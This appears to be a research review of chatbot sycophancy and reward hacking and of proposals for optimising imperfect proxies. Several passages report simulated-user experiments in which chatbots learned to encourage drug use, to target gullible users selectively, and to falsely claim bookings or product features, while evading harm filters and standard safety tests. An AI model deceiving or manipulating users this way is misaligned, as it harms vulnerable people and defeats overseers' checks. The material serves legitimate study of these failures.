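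This is good evidence that a chatbot can become sycophantic without thumbs-up feedback from users, but it doesn't rule out preferences as a cause. Stronger models that had themselves been trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers, so they may have passed on what raters liked. In all three families, the winning answers in the preference data also looked more sycophantic than the losing ones, judging by the activity they produced inside the model. None of this tests what OpenAI did in April 2025, when it added live user reactions to the training of a much larger model.

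Researchers also disagree about base models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models from five families and found that base models seldom abandon an answer when the user objects, while every model with further training abandons its answers. That conflicts with the 68% in the table. Base models have not learned to hold a conversation, so the result may depend heavily on how researchers set up the conversation.

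Developers can try to reduce sycophancy with training examples that reward warranted disagreement, or by adjusting only the parts of a model that seem responsible. They can also alter the model's internal activity while it writes. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and subtracted it. On 20 prompts containing misguided beliefs, sycophancy scores out of 100 fell from 23 to 17, from 27 to 16 and from 22 to 16 in three models, and the answers stayed coherent. With so few prompts, only the drop from 27 to 16 was clearly larger than chance.

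*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. The answers were so similar that a program reading only the text identified the kind correctly just 57.8% of the time, but the activity inside the model distinguished the kinds perfectly. An adjustment that suppresses one kind may therefore leave another in place.

Test scores may also not reflect what users see. Researchers usually send prompts straight to a model through its programming interface, while most people use an app that adds instructions and sometimes a memory of past conversations. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models both ways with the same 1,000 prompts and found that the results differed.

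Most of these tests use another language model as the judge. The advice test uses GPT-4o, in at least one case the version from before the April update. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which examined whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A developer who trains a model to do well on such a test could produce one that the judge rates as frank but users find flattering or needlessly harsh.

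## Training on users whose wishes the system can change

GPT-4o's flattery won approval from people who already liked being told they were right. A chatbot can also raise its ratings by changing the people who give them. It might talk someone out of a request it can't fulfil, or into a decision they feel good about only until they have given their rating. Studying this directly would mean letting a chatbot practise manipulating real people, so the most direct evidence comes from simulations.

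### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They trained it separately in four settings where they expected trouble, repeating the same steps:

1. The chatbot replies to simulated users. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
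2. The researchers treat the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
3. They train the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, learns from single replies marked good or bad, so nobody has to compare two replies to the same message.
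4. The updated chatbot talks to more simulated users.

The table gives the average rating before and after training when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking system fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
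| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the dangers | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree, however extreme the view | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot could find it only through chance variation in its replies. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It encouraged a transplant patient to trust their gut about skipping a dose of an anti-rejection drug, and the simulated patient skipped it and returned delighted. Some of this behaviour carried over to new situations. The chatbot trained to give advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and its booking ratings rose from 2.9 to 7.7 without any training on bookings.

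### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want it to encourage the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot received notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

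When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and behave badly only with them. In one illustration, a restaurant owner called Mateo has shouted at his staff and his wife and asks for help with his anger. Two versions of the message differ only in the notes about him. In one, he is willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the chatbot helps him do so. In the other, he thinks the chatbot's advice is infallible, and it tells him to shout more often.

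The ratings explain why this selective behaviour pays. The last column is calculated for a population in which 2% are gameable.

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained with 2% gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Encouraging every user's worst impulses would sharply lower the average score, so the chatbot gains only if it can tell gameable users from the rest. A company watching the average would see it rise by about 0.39 points, with gameable users accounting for only 0.04 of that. Most of the rise is real improvement, so the average hides the harm to gameable users.

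In further experiments with half the users gameable, the notes didn't mention gullibility, and the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the bad behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. It made more mistakes when the clues were subtle or appeared only in the user's second message. In those cases, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

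### Safeguards and tests that failed

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to every round. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions of the filter, including one that used a list of written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught the worst conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and instead discouraged people from booking. When one user wondered whether subtitles would be tiring at a film festival, it agreed that they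 could be and suggested trying a short film first. The user would probably have noticed a missing ticket, but might never discover that the chatbot encouraged these doubts because the booking system had failed.

Standard tests barely detected the problem. One measured how much a user's hints changed the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions, and another measured how often it completed sentences with toxic text. Lower scores are better on both.

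| Chatbot | Sycophancy on quiz questions | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, all gameable, with safety training | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users looked slightly safer than the original because the test questions contained none of the clues that set off its bad behaviour. Safety training more than halved the scores but left most of the harm in place. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which a company can do but an outside tester usually can't.

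### What simulated users leave uncertain

Manipulation is often easier in the simulations than it would be in real life. The booking system always fails, and harmful actions always lead to a pleasant experience. A real transplant patient who skipped a dose might feel no different, or might ring the hospital. The researchers did not test the chatbots on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since a few people who reward harmful replies would be enough. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but the experiments cannot show how common such people are or how easily a chatbot could recognise them.

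The conversations also had only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not make the behaviour much worse, so persuasion over weeks remains untested. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so it is probably not a quirk of one model.

The experiments provide more evidence of systems exploiting users' wishes than of systems changing them. In the therapy setting, the supposedly gullible users approved only of replies that supported what they already felt tempted to do. Williams and colleagues call such exploitation *feedback gaming*, and distinguish it from tampering, in which a system changes the person more deeply and lastingly. The advice setting comes closer to tampering, because the user is undecided at first and the chatbot's reply affects what they do and then how they feel about it.

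### Which self should judge?

When a system can change what a person wants, the instruction to satisfy their wishes is no longer clear. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a series of decisions. The person's scores for the system's actions depend on their current state of mind. Each action can change that state of mind, which changes how the person scores everything the system does.

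In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob believes them at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary views. His scores are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary views and the system acts once a day for three days. It could do nothing on all three days or show him conspiracy theories each day. The total score for each option depends on whether Bob judges it by his ordinary views or by the views he holds after seeing the conspiracy theories.

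| Who scores the three days | Do nothing | Show every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he is each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 |

A system that maximises either the final verdict or the daily scores turns Bob into a believer, and he is sincerely satisfied afterwards.

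Judging by Bob's earlier wishes can also go wrong. If he is already a believer on the first day, showing him conspiracies every day scores highest by his starting wishes, with a total of 300. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, because the system keeps someone from changing their mind. Without the system, he would have stopped believing after the first day. By the views he would then have held, the best plan is to show him conspiracies once and stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, while showing them every day scores −100.

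Whether the system changes a user also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it maximises Bob's daily scores and he starts with his ordinary views. Over two days, converting him earns 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. From the third day, converting him earns more in total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for permanent changes. If the person's average score after being changed would exceed the best average available without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight could therefore make this problem worse. But planning further ahead can also help, for example by discouraging clickbait, which gains a click today but loses the reader's trust later.

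### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a problem with each.

| Whose wishes the system satisfies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | Creating wishes that are easier to satisfy pays off |
| Their wishes at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their wishes at the start | The system can lock them in, or lead them into a life they come to hate |
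| The wishes they would have had without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
| Their wishes at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how those wishes develop | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Their wishes right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and satisfying it can still change the person |
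| Every set of wishes they might come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how satisfying someone's starting wishes can change that person for the worse. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets started. An assistant that serves this ambition will motivate him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it serves the wishes he had at the start.

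The last objective is the most cautious, since it allows influence only when every version of the person would agree that the system is no worse than nothing. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system leaves him alone. A system trained this way would probably do very little for anyone, because it would have to satisfy every self that each user might become.

These are small invented examples in which the system knows every score in advance. They prove that each objective can fail, not that it usually does. Some of the totals also compare Bob's scores before and after he changes, and nobody can check whether a score of 100 is worth as much to Bob the believer as it would have been to Bob the sceptic. Bond and Lang found a similar problem with surveys, where nobody can check the distance between answers. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often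 manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A system can shift people's wishes even if its designers only want it to predict them. Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a company puts a model to use, the model's predictions influence people, and their changed behaviour becomes training data for the next model. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that ordinary machine learning assumes no model can affect the source of the data.

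The difference comes down to which data a model has to fit. If *m* is a model, its *performative risk* is

its average error on the data that people produce when *m* is in use.

Testing a model on old data measures its error in predicting what people did under an earlier model, or under no model at all. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention in Pearl's sense, like the manager's order to smile.

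Suppose that a video feed predicts what share of Bob's clicks will go to conspiracy videos, and fills the same share of the feed with them. If the feed showed none, 10% of his clicks would still go to such videos, which he would find elsewhere. Suppose also that seeing more of them increases his interest, so that

actual share = 0.1 + 0.8 × predicted share.

A model trained before the feed existed predicts 10%, but once the model is in use, the actual share is 18%. A retrained model predicts 18%, and the actual share rises to 24.4%. After many rounds of retraining, the prediction and the actual share both settle at 50%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The prediction is now exactly right, so checking its accuracy would not reveal a problem.

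The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that such effects made economic forecasting impossible, because publishing a forecast changes the economy. Other scholars replied that a forecast can allow for its own influence. If the outcome changes smoothly as the prediction changes, some prediction will match the outcome it causes, like the 50% in Bob's feed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, and that an efficient method can find them regardless of how they affect people. It also shows that these predictions are often undesirable.

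*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under another name. One difference is visible in Bob's feed, where nobody games the measure and his clicks are still counted correctly, but his interests have changed. A model that predicts satisfaction could likewise remain accurate while it changes what satisfies people.

### What people click on and what they say they want

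Real feeds can depart from what people say they want without changing what those people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined this on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from this ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

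The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with showing the newest tweets. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility in the tweet towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
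| How warmly the reader felt towards those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a normal distribution, people would prefer a random tweet from Twitter's ranking to a random recent one about 52% of the time, but only about 45% of the time if both were political. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because a company that wants people to return would presumably try to please them. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger.

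The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were less angry than Twitter's selection and made readers happier. They were also less partisan, but mainly because the ranking dropped tweets from the other political side, and they contained about as much hostility towards that side as Twitter's selection did. Stated preference is also a proxy objective, and it doesn't account for the people the tweets attack.

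This study compared two lists for the same person at one time, so it can't show that the ranking changed anyone's lasting wishes. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on dislike of political opponents over up to three months. Those experiments would have missed any change in what people chose to post, which affects everybody's feed.

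Several of Carroll and colleagues' objectives require a comparison with a feed without the system, and the newest tweets are a practical stand-in for that feed. The comparison is imperfect because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so after a few years the system has partly shaped whom a user follows.

### Teachers and trainers change people too

Education changes what people want, and so does most good advice. Someone who takes up chess because a friend taught them the game has a new wish, and nobody thinks the friend did anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues accept this point and note that influencing people is the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

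The paper illustrates this with an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercising, but if it does, she will feel energetic and be glad that it did. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy videos. An objective based only on these scores therefore can't favour nudging Diana without also favouring turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Someone who approves of the trainer but not of Bob's feed must be relying on facts that the scores leave out, such as whether the videos are true or whether Diana asked for a trainer.

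Changing users' wishes is not wrong in itself, but a satisfaction maximiser chooses changes badly because it favours whichever wishes will produce the highest ratings. A literature teacher who gets students to care about difficult books may make them harder to please. A system rewarded for their satisfaction could get higher ratings by teaching them to enjoy easy ones. People's values can also become simpler without anyone intending it, in what Nguyen calls value capture, but a maximiser would search for such changes.

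Asking for permission in advance would help in some cases. Diana could tell the trainer on Sunday to ignore her complaints on Monday. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to include such wishes about how one's own wishes should change, which it can't directly represent. Their example of Alice shows why this might not be enough. Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, to protect her health. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order a burger, so the assistant has conflicting instructions from her.

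## Proposals for using a proxy without maximising it

Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared can fail when a system maximises it. A designer with only imperfect objectives can use them more cautiously. Some proposals limit how hard the system optimises, while others change how it interprets the objective or what evidence of people's wishes it receives.

### Stopping before the decline

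Since over-optimisation does harm only after a turning point, a designer could simply stop training early. The difficulty is knowing when.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy and tested it in small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent has to cross. For each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies, each further from the true one than the last. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

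The explanation is geometric. We can describe an agent's behaviour by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, and treat that list as a point in space. A reward is then a direction, and the agent earns more the further its point lies that way. Optimisation moves the point straight along the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what is possible, then along the edge. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, both rise until the point reaches the edge. Along the edge, the proxy can keep rising while the true reward falls.

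Suppose the designer knows that the two directions differ by at most an angle θ. If the point is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the movement. The true reward falls if this angle exceeds 90°. To rule that out, training should stop once

proxy reward gained per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain from moving straight along the proxy's direction.

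For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when a step earns less than half of what an unobstructed step would.

The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues also knew the correct angle, because they had constructed both rewards. If a designer sets θ too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

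### Penalising distance from the original model

Companies that train chatbots commonly use a penalty instead of a fixed stopping point. The system maximises

average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the original model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original will keep writing the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

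Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL divergence penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare. KL divergence depends on how often a model does something unusual, but not on how high the unusual answer scores. A model can therefore produce an extremely overrated answer very occasionally and incur almost no penalty.

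Suppose, for example, that the original model writes an answer scoring at least s with probability 1/s³, and that all these high scores are errors. Writing such answers a fraction 10/s of the time adds at least 10 points to the average score. For s = 1,000, this is one answer in 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. For s = 1,000,000, it is one answer in 100,000, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. The average score rises even though nearly every answer is exactly as good as before. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same strategy would require a divergence of about 500 at s = 100 and 5,000 at s = 1,000, so extreme exploits would never produce a large gain with a small divergence.

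Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores of ordinary generated text looked roughly normally distributed. A search for unusually high-scoring sequences of text found some, but the original chatbot was extremely unlikely to write them. A chatbot altered to produce the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed worse exploits.

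Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty can then raise true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall with reward models that were presumably much like these, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among mediocre answers. A very high score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error in its favour, and selecting more strongly for high scores eventually brings expected quality back to its starting level.

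They also point out that a designer can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the score, so that an exploit worth a million points counts no more than one at the cap. The cap can cause problems where extreme outcomes matter. A share-trading program with capped rewards would get the same score for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser* in 2015. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

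With q = 10%, every action in the best tenth becomes ten times as likely and every other action becomes impossible. Since nothing becomes more than ten times as likely, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. In general,

expected harm ≤ expected harm of ordinary actions / q.

Harm here means a loss that the proxy fails to register, and the bound assumes that it is never negative.

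In the earlier example, 1 answer in 1,000 was an exploit with a proxy score of 10 and a true quality of −3. The table shows what a quantiliser would do with the same answers.

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of chosen answers that are exploits | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −3 |

Best-of-n sampling is a closely related method that takes the best of n sampled actions. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it as simpler than quantilising and almost as good. Selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the same bound holds with n in place of 1/q. In the example, the best of 10 answers had an expected quality of 1.5, slightly below the quantiliser's 1.7.

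Capping the score at a low value works similarly. If every score above 2 counts as 2 and ties are broken at random, the expected quality in the example stays at about 2.1 once the policy writes more than a few hundred answers. A reader's comment under *When to use quantilization* suggests a comparison with pass/fail grading, where nobody gains by exceeding the pass mark.

Taylor also proved that quantilising gives the best guarantee available to a designer who knows only that ordinary actions do limited harm on average. The reason, according to *When to use quantilization*, is that if a method is very likely to choose one particular action, that action may be the one with all the hidden harm. A system that penalises unusual actions has the same weakness if it always takes the action with the best score after the penalty.

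### What choosing q requires

The best value of q depends on the average hidden loss from ordinary actions, k, and on how steeply the proxy score rises as q shrinks. A quantiliser guarantees an expected result of at least

average proxy score of the kept actions − k/q.

An exploit in the example has a hidden loss of 13 points, the difference between 10 and −3, so k = 13/1,000 = 0.013. At q = 1%, the kept answers score 3.43 on average. Subtracting 0.013/0.01 = 1.3 leaves 2.13, which matches the table.

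A designer rarely knows k. Someone who reads 1,000 ordinary answers could easily see no exploits, conclude that k is zero and choose the smallest possible q. If exploits made up 1 answer in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, a quantiliser with q = 1% would choose only exploits. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents that learn from faulty rewards. It leaves the threshold to the designer and lists as an open question when an agent could set it itself.

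Quantilising is not always the right choice either. According to *When to use quantilization*, copying ordinary behaviour is better if the proxy score hardly rises as q shrinks, and plain maximisation can be better if there is a limit to how large the hidden losses can be. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the necessary assumptions hold for a fully autonomous system, whose ordinary-looking actions could have enormous unforeseen effects, good or bad.

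The guarantee is also weak against common harms. If 5% of the replies people write to a friend in trouble are flattering, and these get the highest ratings, a quantiliser with q = 5% would flatter every time. The harm would be 20 times the ordinary level, which is the most the bound permits. Because people almost never wire anyone's face into a smile, quantilising is much better suited to Hibbard's machine.

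Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further, and MIRI lists them among the method's problems. If a system makes ten decisions in a row with q = 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the guarantee barely limits a harm that needs all ten steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but only by assuming that the harms from separate decisions are independent. A chatbot that slowly makes somebody dependent on its approval would break that assumption.

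### Treating the objective as evidence

All of these methods take the proxy's ranking of actions as given. A system could instead treat the objective as evidence of what its designers wanted. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system infers what true objective would have led someone to write the stated one, given the situations they had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps of grass and dirt and writes a reward that does not mention lava. A robot that took the reward literally would treat lava as harmless. Under inverse reward design, the reward provides no evidence about lava, because the designer had no occasion to think about it, so a cautious robot goes round it.

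The calculation needs a model of how people write objectives. Roughly, the chance that a designer writes a given proxy is proportional to

e^(c × true reward that the proxy earns in the test situations),

where c measures the designer's competence. Proxies that work well in the test situations are likely, and how they would work elsewhere makes no difference. A machine that reasoned this way about the instruction "maximise smiles" would infer that smiles are good in places where people smile because they are pleased. It would have no evidence in favour of wired faces.

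*Assistance games* extend this to continuing interaction. The person and the system have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has a reason to observe the person and ask questions. Suppose a chatbot estimates that a piece of advice has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Giving the advice without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 units on average. If the user can tell which case applies and will veto bad advice, asking first is worth 6. If the user is wrong a fraction *e* of the time in either case, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*.

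The system should ask as long as it thinks people make mistakes less than 40% of the time. That estimate comes from its model of human error, and nothing in the game ensures that it is right. If the estimate is too high, the system stops asking, and if it is too low, the system treats worthless approval as informative. When users err half the time, asking is worth only 1, which is less than not asking.

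A system's uncertainty about its objective doesn't help if it is certain of a wrong model of people. Even an accurate model can go out of date, as a model of employers' leniency would have in the labour market Filippas and colleagues studied. People's random mistakes are also easier to allow for than mistakes the system causes. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers more highly, and a system that expected only random error would take those ratings as evidence that people wanted its advice.

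People may also have no stable objective to infer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites experiments in which people's choices systematically violated the axioms that a coherent utility function requires. If someone's wishes change during the conversation, it is also unclear which wishes should count.

When the true reward is uncertain, a system can choose the behaviour with the best worst-case result. Karwowski and colleagues show how to find this behaviour when the true reward could be any reward within an angle θ of the proxy. Finding it amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty on the part of the agent's behaviour that earns no proxy reward, and the penalty grows with θ. This method avoids stopping at an arbitrary point on one training path, but the designer still has to know θ.

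### Several reward models together

A designer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that an exploit that raises one score will not raise the others. The result depends on how the designer combines the scores.

Suppose the earlier example has two reward models, each overrating a different 1 in 1,000 answers. An exploit then scores 10 on one model and −3, its true quality, on the other. Its average score of 3.5 usually still beats the best of 1,000 ordinary answers. Picking the best of 1,000 answers by average score gives an expected quality of about −0.9, worse than the −0.7 from a single model, because there are now twice as many exploits. Picking by the lower of the two scores gives about 3.2, since an exploit can win only if both models overrate it.

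The benefit shrinks as the models' mistakes overlap more. If half of each model's exploits also work on the other, picking by the lower score gives an expected quality of only about 0.8. If all of them do, the second model adds nothing. Reward models with the same design and training data are likely to share many mistakes. For example, every model trained on Meta's heart reactions would presumably have learned that users give hearts to goodbyes.

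Models that predict different things are less likely to be wrong about the same answer, and companies usually combine several signals, as Meta did with predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. But a weighted sum lets a large gain on one signal make up for a loss on another. Using the lowest score instead prevents this, but it also rejects good answers that any one model underrates.

### Ratings given in hindsight

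Using more reward models doesn't help if raters are mistaken when they give their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting the rating after the person knows how things turned out. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Once the person knows the consequences, optimistic talk no longer raises the rating.

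Waiting for real consequences is slow and can expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated them. In one of their three settings, a chatbot advises a customer on which of three products to buy. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model plays the customer, simulates what happens after the purchase, and judges the conversation. The simulation can be inaccurate without giving the chatbot a reason to deceive, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

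Liang and colleagues measured the true value of each decision. Buying a product that lacked the feature the customer needed counted as −1, and buying nothing counted as 0. Buying a suitable product counted as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim, for instance, that televisions had an 8K screen when none of them did. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true value.

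The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots in a simulated shop, half with each version. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
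| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings could not distinguish the two chatbots, so a live test that relied on them would have missed the problem. Participants' immediate ratings also correlated significantly with the true value of their decisions only when they used the hindsight-trained chatbot.

Shopping is a favourable case because the outcome is a simple fact, such as whether the television has an 8K screen. Even so, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had wrongly put them off buying. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, long-term consequences need a more adaptive simulation. For the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner, the simulator would have to predict how she would react and how he would feel about it months later. His later judgement could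 also depend on what the chatbot had persuaded him to believe, in which case hindsight would not be independent of the advice.

### Written principles and rubrics

Written standards can also replace ratings. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a list of principles to choose between answers. These choices train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. A *rubric* is more specific, listing criteria for a good answer to a particular request. A judge model marks the answer on each criterion, and a program adds up the marks.

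Written standards have advantages over user ratings such as thumbs and hearts. People can read them, argue about them and change them without collecting new ratings. With a written principle, a judge can mark flattery down even if users enjoy it. A reward model trained on those users' ratings wouldn't learn to do this, however many ratings it had. A principle can also protect people who are affected by a response but never rate it, such as a user's sister.

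But the chatbot still trains on a number, now the judge's verdict on whether an answer meets the standard. Suppose a rubric for the man's question gives one mark each for acknowledging his feelings, mentioning his sister's point of view, suggesting a next step and avoiding flattery. A reply could say that his sister may be upset, tell him in measured language that he owes her nothing, and suggest a quiet evening to himself. A judge might well give it all four marks. Adding a criterion would catch this reply, but not the next one that meets the rubric's wording without serving its purpose.

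In the experiments with hindsight, using a language model instead of human raters as the judge in training did not prevent the chatbot from learning to deceive. The improvement came from changing the information the judge had when it gave its verdict. A rubric's value similarly depends on whether the judge has the facts needed to tell if an answer was good, and the judge usually has only the conversation.

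Other results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest caution. For example, Williams and colleagues' filter based on written principles was unreliable, and the 2026 survey concluded that judges that reason in words are not necessarily harder to exploit. With written principles, the proxy is therefore a model's interpretation of a text rather than users' reactions. This is often a better proxy, since the text can express what people want on reflection, but a company that trains on a rubric still needs separate evidence that the answers have improved.

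### Whether optimisation needs a fixed limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David argue that better objectives cannot be enough. They think developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. The limit could be a rule to stop training early, with a safety margin, or a cap on the model's size that prevents it from optimising past a certain point.

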